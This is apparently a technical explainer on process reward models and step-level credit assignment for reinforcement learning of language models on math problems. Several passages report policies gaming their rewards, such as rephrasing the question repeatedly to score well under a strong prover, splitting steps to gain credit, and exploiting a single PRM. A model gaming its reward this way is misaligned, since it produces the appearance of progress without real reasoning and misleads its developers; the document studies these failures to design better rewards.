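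The restatement in the first row is correct but makes no progress. Its prefix value of 0.5 comes entirely from the problem. The third row repairs the mistake in the second and is the most useful step in the table. Strict first-error labelling still marks it wrong because the solution still contains 16/80. Such labelling is a poor fit for models that reason at length and often correct themselves.

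The method in the last row is sound, but $3^{100}$ has 48 digits, and a policy that is unreliable at long multiplication will nearly always fail from there. (It is easier to use the fact that the remainders of the powers of 3 repeat every six steps, which gives 4.) If the policy gets better at arithmetic, the same step will have a higher prefix value. Prefix values and progress therefore go out of date during training, but correctness labels remain valid. Correctness is also the only one of the three scores that marks striking out the sixes as an error.

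In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue against correctness as a training target. They argue that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps to reach an answer, and that process rewards should serve only to get more final answers right. This is persuasive if only the final answer matters, but a developer who also wants reasoning that people can trust, as Lightman and colleagues did, still has a reason to score correctness.

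### Progress adds up to the outcome

Let $s_0$ be the problem, $s_t$ the partial solution after $t$ steps and $V(s_t)$ its prefix value. The progress of step $t$ is $\Delta_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1})$. After the last step $T$ there is nothing left to sample, so $V(s_T)$ is simply the outcome reward $R$. If we add up the progress of all steps, every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain:

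$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = V(s_T) - V(s_0) = R - V(s_0)$$

By the telescoping identity, the progress of a solution's lines adds up to its final value minus its starting value. In solution C, whose only error is converting 1/4 to 40% in its last line, the prefix values might be 0.5 before the first line, then 0.75, 0.875 and 0. Its three lines then make progress of +0.25, +0.125 and −0.875, for a total of −0.5. GRPO estimates the same total by subtracting the group mean from the reward. Before dividing by the standard deviation, it gives the full −0.5 to every line of C. Scoring progress instead divides the total among the lines, so only the line with the error gets a negative score.

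Progress is also equal to a step's advantage in reinforcement learning, which is the expected reward after taking that step minus the expected reward if the policy chooses a step itself. For a language model, taking a step only adds text, and no reward arrives before the end, so these two expected rewards are $V(s_t)$ and $V(s_{t-1})$. Because $V(s_{t-1})$ is the average of $V(s_t)$ over the steps the policy might take, progress averages zero at every point, and a correct step that the policy nearly always takes gets hardly any credit.

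An outcome reward already gives this credit on average. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient for step $a_t$ by $R$. Given the text up to and including that step, $R$ has an average of $V(s_t)$. Subtracting $V(s_{t-1})$ makes no difference to the average update, because it does not depend on the step and so acts as a baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_{t-1})\big]$$

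*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that the same holds for GRPO with large groups, apart from a division by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p = V(s_0)$ is the policy's success rate on the problem. Measuring the policy's own progress can therefore make updates much less noisy without changing their average.

This credit applies only to the training problems. Pang and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with outcome rewards to find inputs that make a text-processing function produce a given output. On new functions of similar difficulty, the model worked backward from the function's definition in 85% of its solutions. On three harder sets of problems, it did so less than half the time and otherwise tried whole answers by brute force.

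### Sampling in place of a critic

VinePPO, which Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures the policy's own progress during training. Like Math-Shepherd, it estimates the value of the prefix after each step by sampling continuations, but it samples them from the current policy. These estimates replace the critic's predictions in PPO, and a step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. In experiments on mathematics problems, VinePPO outperformed PPO with a learned critic.

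Math-Shepherd uses its estimates to train a PRM, which then has to judge solutions it has not seen. VinePPO avoids the PRM's errors, and its estimates reflect the current policy, but they are noisy. With eight continuations and a prefix value near 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18 for one estimate and 0.25 for the difference between two. The latter is as large as the progress of C's first line and twice that of its second. The noise averages out over many updates, and more continuations reduce it but use more tokens.

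VinePPO uses the policy's own advantages, so Setlur and colleagues regard it as a special case in which step rewards give the same update as outcome rewards when the estimates are exact. They expected much larger gains from measuring how well a different model could finish the solution.

### Progress under a different policy

Setlur and colleagues call this second model the prover. The policy writes a step, and the step earns a bonus equal to the change in the prover's chance of success. A process advantage verifier (PAV) is a PRM that learns to predict this bonus. During reinforcement learning, step $t$ gets the credit

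$$V^{\pi}(s_t) + \alpha\,\big[V^{\mu}(s_t) - V^{\mu}(s_{t-1})\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\mu$ the prover and $\alpha$ the weight of the bonus. A step gets only its own bonus. If it also got the bonuses of all later steps, they would telescope and add nothing to the outcome reward, as in potential-based shaping. If the prover is the policy itself, the bonus only multiplies the average update by $1+\alpha$.

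The bonus is close to zero for good and bad steps alike if the prover is too weak or too strong. A prover that is too weak fails from almost any point in a solution, so its chance of success is close to 0 before and after any step. One that is too strong solves the problem from almost any point, even after a useless restatement or a mistake, so its chance of success barely changes either.

One way to get a prover of adjustable strength is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep the best attempt. If the prover can always recognize a correct answer, its chance of success rises from $V$ with one attempt to $1-(1-V)^K$ with $K$ attempts. Suppose one possible next step leads to a prefix value of 0.05 and another to 0.15.

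| Prover | Value after the worse step | Value after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Best of 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Best of 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The right prover strength depends on the problem. If the two values were 0.5 and 0.7, the best-of-4 prover would shrink the difference from 0.2 to about 0.05.

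A prover must distinguish between the policy's possible steps and also favor the ones that help the policy. A prover that is excellent at long multiplication would not penalize writing out $3^{100}$, although the policy will fail from there. Assuming exact values, Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one small update improves the policy. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's possible steps, and shrinks as those advantages conflict with the policy's own. A prover weaker than the policy can satisfy both conditions, so using a prover differs from imitating a better model.

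The first test was a toy task in which a small network had to produce a hidden sequence of five tokens somewhere in its output. With a suitable prover, training reached 100% accuracy in 350 rounds, while outcome rewards alone were ineffective. Only provers of intermediate strength helped. The values in this test were almost exact, so it shows what the method can do when the PRM makes almost no errors.

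The main experiments used Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on problems from MATH. One set used a PAV to guide beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the most promising. The search was more than 8% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and picking one with an ORM. The abstract reports that it was 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient, while the detailed results report 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest. Best of 4 was a better prover than best of 2 or best of 32, and the 27-billion-parameter policy gained more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from acting as its own prover.

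In reinforcement learning, policies with 2 and 9 billion parameters were about 7 percentage points more accurate when trained with process advantage verifier (PAV) rewards than with an outcome reward model (ORM). The PAV-trained policies needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples to match the ORM-trained policies' accuracy, and they solved more of the problems that the original model had failed in 256 attempts. The prover with 2 billion parameters worked best for both policy sizes, even though the policies surpassed it within a few updates.

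These are large gains, especially as *DeepSeekMath* had found improvements of only 1 to 2% from a PRM. But the sample count excludes the work of training the PAV, which took over 300,000 partial solutions with 20 continuations each. The baseline was also a learned ORM, and solutions were limited to 512 tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about the much longer solutions of current models.

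Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding each step with a strong prover's prefix value instead of the change in that value. The policy learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after any number of restatements, so each one earned a high score. A progress reward would have given each restatement about zero.

### Reading progress from the model's confidence

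Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO-VPS*, avoid both continuations and a PRM. They append the known correct answer $y^*$ to the partial solution and read off the probability that the policy gives to it. The score of segment $k$ is the change in this probability, which they add to the outcome advantage from GRPO (without the division by the standard deviation):

$$A_{i,k} = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G) + \alpha\,\big[\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{\le k}) - \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z_{<k})\big]$$

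Here $z_{\le k}$ is the text up to the end of segment $k$, and $\alpha = 1.2$. The method finds tokens where the policy was especially uncertain about what to write next and puts about four of them in each segment, rather than cutting the solution at line breaks.

This probability measures how likely the policy is to give the right answer if it had to answer immediately, while the prefix value allows it to keep reasoning. On a hard problem, finding the right approach may raise the prefix value from 0.1 to 0.8 without making an immediate answer any more likely to be right. Scoring steps by the change in this probability would then give most of the credit to the final calculations. The changes still telescope, but they sum to the total rise in this probability over the solution rather than to the outcome.

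This may explain why the confidence signal works badly alone. On MATH, the model scored 72.0% after training with both signals, 68.8% with outcome rewards alone and 50.1% with the confidence signal alone. The untrained model scored 22.6%, so the confidence signal does carry information.

GRPO-VPS raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 41.0% with GRPO to 43.6% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 51.2% to 52.3% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Solutions also became 11 to 14% shorter. The accuracy gains are modest, and on the larger model GRPO with a published PRM did almost as well, at 52.0%.

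Wang, Zhu and colleagues also compared the confidence changes with the human labels in PRM800K. The F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.80 for five models of different sizes, but calling every step good would score 0.75 if 60% of the steps were good. The test also left out neutral steps, which include the correct but useless ones that a measure of progress should identify.

### Tying correctness to the outcome

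The conditional reward model (CRM), from Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, combines correctness with the chance of success. For each step, it estimates the probability $h_t$ that the solution goes irretrievably wrong at this step, given that it has not done so before. The probability that the solution is still sound after step $t$ is then

$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-h_k)$$

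and the reward for the step is $r_t = \log(1-h_t)$. The rewards of all steps add up to $\log S_T$, the log of the predicted probability that the final answer is correct. If the three lines of C have $h$ values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, $S$ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 to 0.081, and the rewards are about −0.11, −0.11 and −2.30.

Lightman and colleagues also multiplied step probabilities, but only after training the PRM. CRM trains the product itself, $S_T$, to match the outcome. The loss for a correct solution is $-\log S_T$. For a wrong one, it is $-\log(1-S_T)$ plus a term that trains the model to place the error at the right step.

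CRM treats $\log S_t$ as the log-likelihood of eventually reaching a correct answer, but $S_t$ ignores later mistakes. It always starts at 1, even if the policy solves the problem only half the time. It also can never rise, so the repair in the bakery example could not earn a positive reward. Since that solution ends with the right answer, training would push CRM to accept the 16/80 as well. CRM is thus closer to a correctness score, but one trained to accept any mistake in a solution that ends with the right answer.

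The product also needs labels for the first wrong step to find errors. Without them, CRM picked a correct solution from 128 candidates for 38.2% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 44.8% for majority voting. CRM's accuracy rose to 47.6% when a tenth of the data had these labels and to 56.6% when all of it did. An ordinary PRM reached 54.6%. The labels came from Math-Shepherd, so they mark where continuations stopped reaching the correct answer.

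Zhang, Shan and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with each reward. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks was 48.5% with CRM rewards and no check of the final answer, 43.7% with only a check of the final answer, and 36.9% with an ordinary PRM. Excluding two AIME contests of 30 problems each reduces CRM's lead over answer checking from 4.8 points to 2.3. Combining CRM with answer checking gave the best average, 49.6%.

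### Training and choosing

| Target | What it asks of the labeller | Must labels follow the policy? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Read the step and check that it follows | No | Finding errors; choosing solutions with sound reasoning |
| Prefix value | Know the final answer and finish the solution many times | Yes | Choosing solutions with correct answers |
| Progress | Estimate the prefix value before and after the step | Yes, or follow a chosen prover | Giving credit during training |

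For training, progress fits best because a policy gradient needs advantages. If each correct step earned a point, the policy could increase its reward by restating earlier steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests rewarding each step with the logarithm of the probability that it is correct, which, like CRM's reward, is never positive. Extra steps can then never raise the total, so the policy has an incentive to leave out steps, including useful ones.

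Measuring progress doesn't help when choosing among finished solutions. The progress of a solution's steps sums to its final value minus $V(s_0)$, and $V(s_0)$ is the same for every solution to a problem, so ranking solutions by total progress gives the same order as ranking them by predicted outcome. During beam search, the partial solutions still differ in how they might end, and both prefix value and progress matter. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which ranking by prefix value alone keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20, because the first started from a higher chance of success.

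An experiment by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues shows how much the choice between correctness and prefix value depends on the task. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on different labels. They then used the PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven benchmarks, and to look for the first error in ProcessBench solutions.

| Source of the labels | Training examples | Accuracy when choosing among 8 solutions | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
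|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three PRMs rank in opposite orders on choosing solutions and finding errors. They differ little in choosing solutions, and a simple majority vote did better than all of them, with 66.2%. They differ much more in finding errors, where human labels did clearly better despite being the smallest dataset and covering only MATH problems. The lead of human labels over sampled continuations was largest on the harder competition problems, but sampled continuations did better on grade-school problems, with an F1 score of 74.0 against 68.2.

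## How do step scores become credit within a group?

A PRM gives one score per step, while a policy gradient method needs an advantage for every token. *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, also describes a version of GRPO that uses step scores. Later methods differ from this version mainly in what they compare each score with and in how much the final answer affects the advantages.

### Adding up normalized scores

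In process-supervised GRPO, a PRM scores every step of every solution in the group. The training program computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all these scores together and uses them to normalize each score. Every token in step $k$ of solution $i$ then receives the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end:

$$\hat{A}_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{K_i} \frac{r_{i,j}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

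Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in solution $i$, and $K_i$ is the number of steps in that solution. A token's credit includes the scores of later steps but not earlier ones, because the token can only influence text that comes after it.

Suppose a PRM scores each line of the four bakery solutions 1 if it is sound and 0 if it is wrong. In B, the struck-out sixes score 0, but the last line scores 1 because 1/4 is 25%. (Strict first-error labelling would also give that line 0.) Every line of D scores 0, because the later lines use the wrong fraction. Seven of the twelve lines score 1, so the mean is 0.583 and the standard deviation is 0.493. After normalization, a sound line gets +0.845 and a wrong one −1.183.

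| Solution | Step scores | Credit for line 1 | Credit for line 2 | Credit for line 3 | Credit per line from the outcome alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | +2.54 | +1.69 | +0.85 | +1 |
| B | 1, 0, 1 | +0.51 | −0.34 | +0.85 | +1 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | +0.51 | −0.34 | −1.18 | −1 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | −3.55 | −2.37 | −1.18 | −1 |

With outcome rewards, dividing by 16 received zero net credit across A and C, while the fallacy received +1. With step scores, the division receives +1.35 and the fallacy −0.34, so the update favors the sound method.

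C's second line is correct but gets −0.34, the same as the fallacy in B, because its own +0.85 is outweighed by the −1.18 of the line after it. When future scores are summed, a correct step followed by a mistake can get the same credit as a mistake followed by a correct step. Summing still makes sense because if the policy often makes mistakes after a certain kind of step, that step should get some of the penalty. It takes many samples to tell whether dividing by 16 is such a step. In a single group, C's mistake is bad luck, and the division before it gets part of the penalty.

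*DeepSeekMath* compared training with step scores to training with one score per solution, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Step scores gave better results on two benchmarks, but only by 1 to 2%. In both versions a learned reward model produced the scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether step scores would also beat a program that checks the answer, which is the usual alternative today.

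### What to compare a score with

The order of the two operations matters. A program can also sum the raw scores first and then normalize the sums, either over all lines in the group or only over lines at the same position. Or it can skip the summing and give each line its own normalized score. The table shows the results of all four methods for the bakery group.

| Line | Normalize, then add up | Add up, then normalize over the group | Add up, then normalize by position | Own score only |
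|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, line 3 (sound) | +0.85 | −0.09 | +1.00 | +0.85 |
| B, line 2 (wrong) | −0.34 | −0.09 | 0 | −1.18 |
| C, line 2 (sound) | −0.34 | −0.09 | 0 | +0.85 |
| C, line 3 (wrong) | −1.18 | −1.14 | −1.00 | −1.18 |
| D, line 1 (wrong) | −3.55 | −1.14 | −1.61 | −1.18 |

Normalizing the sums over the whole group gives the last line of the flawless solution a slightly negative credit. Each sum of raw scores covers only the lines that remain, so late lines tend to have smaller sums than early ones. Comparing only lines at the same position removes this effect, but it assumes that the third line of one solution does roughly the same job as the third line of another. That holds for the bakery problem, but not for long solutions that take different routes.

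Only the own-score rule separates C's second line from B's, because both sums are 1 and no way of normalizing them would make them differ. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) uses this rule for agents that operate graphical interfaces, and DM-PRM, the decision-model method described earlier, also uses it. The rule's weakness is that a step gets no credit or blame for what it leads to. Writing out $3^{100}$ in full would keep its good score no matter how often the long division afterwards goes wrong.

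Which rule is better depends on what the scores measure. Progress scores already take the future into account. Adding them up from step $k$ onward gives $R - V(s_{k-1})$ by the telescoping identity, which brings back the noisy final outcome that progress scores were supposed to replace. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) therefore uses each step's change in value directly as its process advantage. Correctness scores contain no information about the future, so summing them adds information about later steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also uses future scores, but takes the lowest one instead of the sum.

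A third option is to normalize within each solution. A and D would then get no step credit, since their scores do not vary, so this only makes sense together with an outcome reward. If the program subtracts each solution's mean score and adds the outcome advantage, C's lines get −0.67, −0.67 and −1.67. They still average −1, as they would without a PRM. The step scores then redistribute credit within a solution but cannot raise a wrong solution's average credit. *PRPO* (2026) has a related aim and shifts the normalized PRM scores to align them with the outcome advantages.

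### Adding step credit to outcome credit

Most developers who can check final answers want to keep that check when they use step scores. The obvious way to combine the two is to add a step bonus to the outcome reward, but in GRPO the result depends on whether they add the bonus before or after normalization.

In the group with two solutions like C and two like D, every answer is wrong. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for each sound line. The rewards are now 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the advantages are +1 for the solutions like C and −1 for those like D. A bonus of 10 per line would have given the same advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this in general for groups in which every attempt fails: as long as the bonus causes most of the differences in reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its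 weight. In a group with both right and wrong answers, the 0.01 bonus would have little effect.

Pooling many steps makes this worse because the largest possible normalized value grows with the number of samples, from 1.5 among 4 to about 14 among 200. In experiments with agents, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* measured both positive and negative advantages of magnitude 5 to 9.

Normalizing the outcome and step scores separately before adding them avoids the cancellation. DM-PRM and the method for GUI agents both do this. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) include it as one of three fixes to GRPO with step scores in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (PASS). They call the problem "channel contamination" and normalize process, outcome and format rewards independently within each group.

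PASS also divides the sum over future steps by the number of steps in it, which turns it into an average. With a plain sum, a policy can gain credit by splitting steps. If it splits A's first line into two shorter lines, both sound, the credit for the first line rises from 2.54 to 3.16, although the solution is no better. When scores are below the group mean, the incentive reverses, and a policy can lose less by stopping early. With the average, the same split would slightly lower the credit for A's first line, from 0.85 to 0.79, so the policy gains nothing by splitting. Finally, PASS groups neighboring parts of a solution with similar scores into one chunk and gives the whole chunk the same credit. Wang, Tian and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO in every setting they tried, with a PRM on mathematics and with a teacher model's probabilities on questions that require several facts.

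Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, tested a reward that combines a solution's average PRM score and the correctness of its answer into one number before normalization. All three models they trained with this reward had lower average accuracy over eight mathematics benchmarks than with plain GRPO, by 1.4 to 3.1 points.

### Using the PRM only when the answers give no signal

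*VeriGate* uses the PRM's scores only when every answer in a group is wrong. For each step, it adds up the scores from that step onward, normalizes the sums over the group and uses the results as advantages. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO. If every answer is right, it does nothing with the group.

In the group with two solutions like C and two like D, this gives C's three lines credits of +1.96, +0.65 and −0.65, and gives every line of D −0.65. C's sound second line now gets positive credit because the other solutions in the group are worse.

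Groups in which every attempt fails are common. On the MATH dataset, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO over the data. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share fell only from 41.7% to 39.3%. On the harder problems used in *DAPO*, the share stayed above 77% for both models.

The developers also tested the gate separately from the step-level credit. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, which was 24.8% with plain GRPO.

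| How the PRM's scores enter | PRM on every group | PRM only when every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied into one score per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Step by step, with future scores added up | 21.7% | 27.8% |

The gate mattered more than the form of the credit. Both versions did worse than GRPO with no PRM when the gate was absent. Adding the gate made even the crude product of scores helpful, and step-level credit then added only about one more point. Summing future scores was useful in gated training, as using each step's own score instead lowered the average to 25.3%.

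The gains over GRPO are 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The abstract's "20% and 12%" are averages of relative gains, in which going from two to three solved AIME problems counts as a 50% gain. About two-thirds of the smaller model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC. Dr. GRPO, a variant without a PRM, reached 26.6%, so the comparison between gated and ungated training is stronger evidence for the method than its lead over the best alternative.

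*VeriGate* also argues that its advantages are harder to exploit. If the policy learns a style that raises every summed score for a problem by the same amount or factor, normalization removes the increase. But if the style appears in only some of the samples, those samples still gain an advantage over the rest. To check for exploitation, the developers trained on problems that GRPO had failed to solve and had a second PRM score the results. The policy trained on multiplied scores got 0.51 from its training PRM and 0.03 from the second PRM. The policy trained with VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that its reasoning had improved in ways that do not depend on a single PRM. But both policies solved under 2% of these problems.

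The gate has a price: in any group with mixed answers, credit within solutions is as crude as in ordinary GRPO.

### Rewards that rarely differ

Even after separate normalization, two rewards can have very different influence on training. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, explain why. They call the share of groups in which a reward differs between solutions its density, $\pi_k$, and measure the reward's total influence on a batch by the sum of its squared advantages. Normalization makes this sum equal to $G-1$ in every group where the reward differs, and it is zero in the others. Over a batch of $B$ groups the total is therefore

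$$E_k = B\,\pi_k\,(G-1)$$

A reward that differs in four times as many groups has four times the influence. Density-aware reward aggregation (DARA) makes the rewards' total influence equal by multiplying each reward's advantages by $\sqrt{\pi_{\max}/\pi_k}$, where $\pi_k$ is the density of reward $k$ and $\pi_{\max}$ is the highest density of any reward in the batch. DARA recomputes these weights for every batch and caps them at 5 in the mathematics experiments.

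The imbalance could be large for step scores. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 15% of groups of 16 solutions contain both right and wrong answers, while a PRM's scores differ in nearly every group. Restoring the balance would require weighting the outcome reward by about 2.6. Applying DARA to step scores is an extrapolation, because Zheng and colleagues tested it only with rewards for whole responses, such as correctness, format and length.

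In those tests DARA mainly made learning faster. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call tools in the required format (a format reward of 0.8) after 14 or 15 training steps, compared with 19 for separate normalization alone and 34 for GRPO, which sums the rewards before normalizing them. Final tool-calling accuracy was about the same as with separate normalization. On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model took 50 to 56 steps instead of 142 to keep 99% of its responses within a length limit.

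However, the weights depend on how rare a signal is, not on how much it matters. In the mathematics runs, the length reward was rarer, so DARA strengthened it at the expense of correctness. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the version that strengthens both positive and negative advantages had an accuracy of 56.0% after 50 steps, compared with 57.5% for separate normalization alone. A second version that strengthens only positive advantages reached 58.3%.

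### Credit up to the first error

VPPO, the method in *Save the Good Prefix*, uses a PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution. Liu and colleagues argue that where the first error occurs has a clear answer, while it is hard to say whether a step deserves a 0.6 or a 0.7. They used a published 7-billion-parameter PRM and counted the first step it scored below 0.8 as the first error, a threshold they chose on ProcessBench.

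Each token of a correct solution gets a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first error get $\alpha = 0.5$ and the rest get 0. The program averages these values over each solution, takes the mean $m$ of the averages over the group and subtracts it:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1-m & \text{if the solution is correct}\\ \alpha-m & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ comes before the first error}\\ -m & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ comes later}\end{cases}$$

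There is no division by the standard deviation, since Liu and colleagues found that it could produce extreme values.

For the bakery group, with lines of equal length, the four averages are 1, 1, 0.33 and 0, so $m$ is 0.58. All lines of A and B get +0.42, C's first two lines get −0.08 even though they are sound, and C's last line and all of D get −0.58. A sound beginning gets positive credit only if $m$ is below 0.5, which happens when the policy fails more often than it succeeds. For example, in a group with two solutions like C and two like D, C's sound lines get +0.33. A variant for stronger models raises any negative credit for a sound beginning to zero. Neither version corrects B's credit, because VPPO checks for errors only in solutions with a wrong answer.

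In the first experiments, the policy had to label its steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and it learned to split its work into many small steps. A large step containing an error gets no credit, but if the policy splits that step up, the correct pieces before the error do. Liu and colleagues therefore gave no credit to the last N tokens of the correct opening steps, where N is the number of tokens in the problem statement. The number of steps then grew much less, and accuracy improved.

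| Model | GRPO | Share of correct steps as a reward for the whole solution | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

These are averages over eight mathematics benchmarks with 16 samples per problem. The method in the middle column also uses the position of the first error, but gives all tokens of a solution the same credit. Its poor results on the two base models suggest that VPPO gains from placing credit on the right steps, not only from ranking wrong solutions by how far they got. The gains are modest, and on the 8-billion-parameter model about two-thirds of the gain comes from one contest. VPPO also solved more AIME problems at least once in 128 attempts, with 59.9% against 53.3% on the 8-billion-parameter model. Training steps took about 1.1 times as long as with GRPO. Liu and colleagues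 prove a far larger saving in samples for a simplified tree of reasoning steps.

Their case for preserving sound beginnings rests on two observations. Among 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step, and the part before the first error made up 34% of the steps on average. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, the policy failed in all 32 attempts but succeeded at least once when it continued from the sound part of one of them. The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policy got 32 new tries from each beginning, up to 1,024 per problem, and some of the successes may be due to the extra tries.

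### Replacing the wrong step

Another experiment casts doubt on how much a correct beginning helps on very hard problems. Yang, Bai and colleagues (*InT*, 2026) collected 334 olympiad-level problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, then had the model continue from different points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Average success rate |
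|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.098% |
| The sound part of a failed solution | 31 | 0.073% |
| The sound part and the original error | 29 | 0.071% |
| The sound part and a replacement for the error | 80 | 1.56% |

Continuing from the sound part was no better than starting over, and removing the error made almost no difference. Each step in the sound part may be correct, but the prefix value is still close to zero. Penalizing the wrong step, however precisely, would make the mistake less likely but would probably achieve little, because the policy's alternatives for that step are hardly better.

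In intervention training (InT), the model writes the better step itself. It compares its own failed solution with a reference solution, such as one written by a person, to find the first error, and then writes a single step to replace it. Yang and colleagues discard replacements that contain the final answer so that the model cannot memorize it. They fine-tune the model on the steps before the error followed by the replacement, and then start ordinary reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the new step directly, while a policy gradient could do so only after the policy sampled it.

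The success of the replacements depends mainly on the reference solution. Without it, they led to a success rate of only 0.17%. The size of the model that writes them matters less. Replacements from a 30-billion-parameter model raised the rate to 2.87%. InT is therefore an option for problems that come with worked solutions, but not for unsolved problems.

InT followed by reinforcement learning raised the original model's accuracy by nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. That gain includes whatever reinforcement learning would have achieved without InT. The method also suits long solutions. In more than 60% of the failed solutions, the first error came after the 50th step, so outcome rewards would have penalized many correct steps.

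### Step credit from shared beginnings

GRPO with only outcome rewards already gives different credit to different steps when the sampled solutions begin with the same text. For example, a group might contain two solutions, A and C, that share their first two lines. A then correctly converts 1/4 to 25%, while C converts it to 40%. A's advantage is +1 and C's is −1. The shared lines receive both advantages, which cancel to zero, so only the two conversion lines keep their credit. A good PRM would assign credit the same way.

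*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that this holds in general. GRPO produces the same update as a method that scores each shared stretch of text by averaging the outcome rewards of all the solutions that contain it, subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prefix value, like Math-Shepherd's soft labels. In the full bakery group, A, B and C share their first line and have an average reward of 2/3. Each copy of the line gets credit of (0.667 − 0.5)/0.5, or +0.33, and the three copies add up to the net +1 found earlier. The proof assumes that all tokens in the group have equal weight and that each batch of samples is used for only one update.

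How much step credit this provides depends on how long the solutions stay identical, token for token. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with groups of six and found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups. Two solutions that begin with the same word count as overlapping, so this figure doesn't show that the overlap was long. The shared portion grew considerably during training as the policy's solutions became more alike. But once a solution differs from all the others in its group, its remaining tokens all get the same credit, and in a long solution that can be nearly all of them. VinePPO and methods that sample solutions as a tree create the overlap deliberately, which requires more sampling.

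Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in this hidden step credit. Suppose three of six solutions share a beginning and have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while the other three each have a reward of 0.5. The shared beginning averages 0.33, below the group mean of 0.42, so it gets a credit of −0.22 in each of the three solutions. The update makes this beginning less likely, even though the best solution starts with it. Their variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's credit by the number of solutions that share it, so that the beginning counts once.

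Whether this is a flaw is debatable. Text that the policy writes more often has to count more often for the average update to follow the gradient of the expected reward, as in Williams's proof. Solutions with this beginning did score below average. λ-GRPO's division gives up that guarantee but increases exploration, which can help when a rare excellent solution starts like many bad ones. Sullivan and Koller built a toy task of this kind, in which a small model had to find the best path through a tree. In one setting, GRPO never chose the best path late in training, and λ-GRPO chose it 75% of the time.

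Across five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO when training included no penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. The gap is larger without the penalty partly because GRPO lowered the model's average from 51.8% before training. For a small Llama model, λ-GRPO raised the average from GRPO's 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty, but did slightly worse than GRPO with it. All four λ-GRPO runs reached their best validation accuracy in fewer steps than GRPO, and computing the weights added about ten seconds to a training run.

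## Why can graded rewards speed up policy-gradient learning?

A graded reward gives credit for partial success. It can score every step, or score whole solutions on a scale with more than two levels, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Graded rewards can speed up learning by distinguishing between solutions that get the same outcome reward, reducing noise in the credit for each step, and letting the policy find a long solution piece by piece. A reward may do one of these without the others, and the theorems that support them rest on different assumptions.

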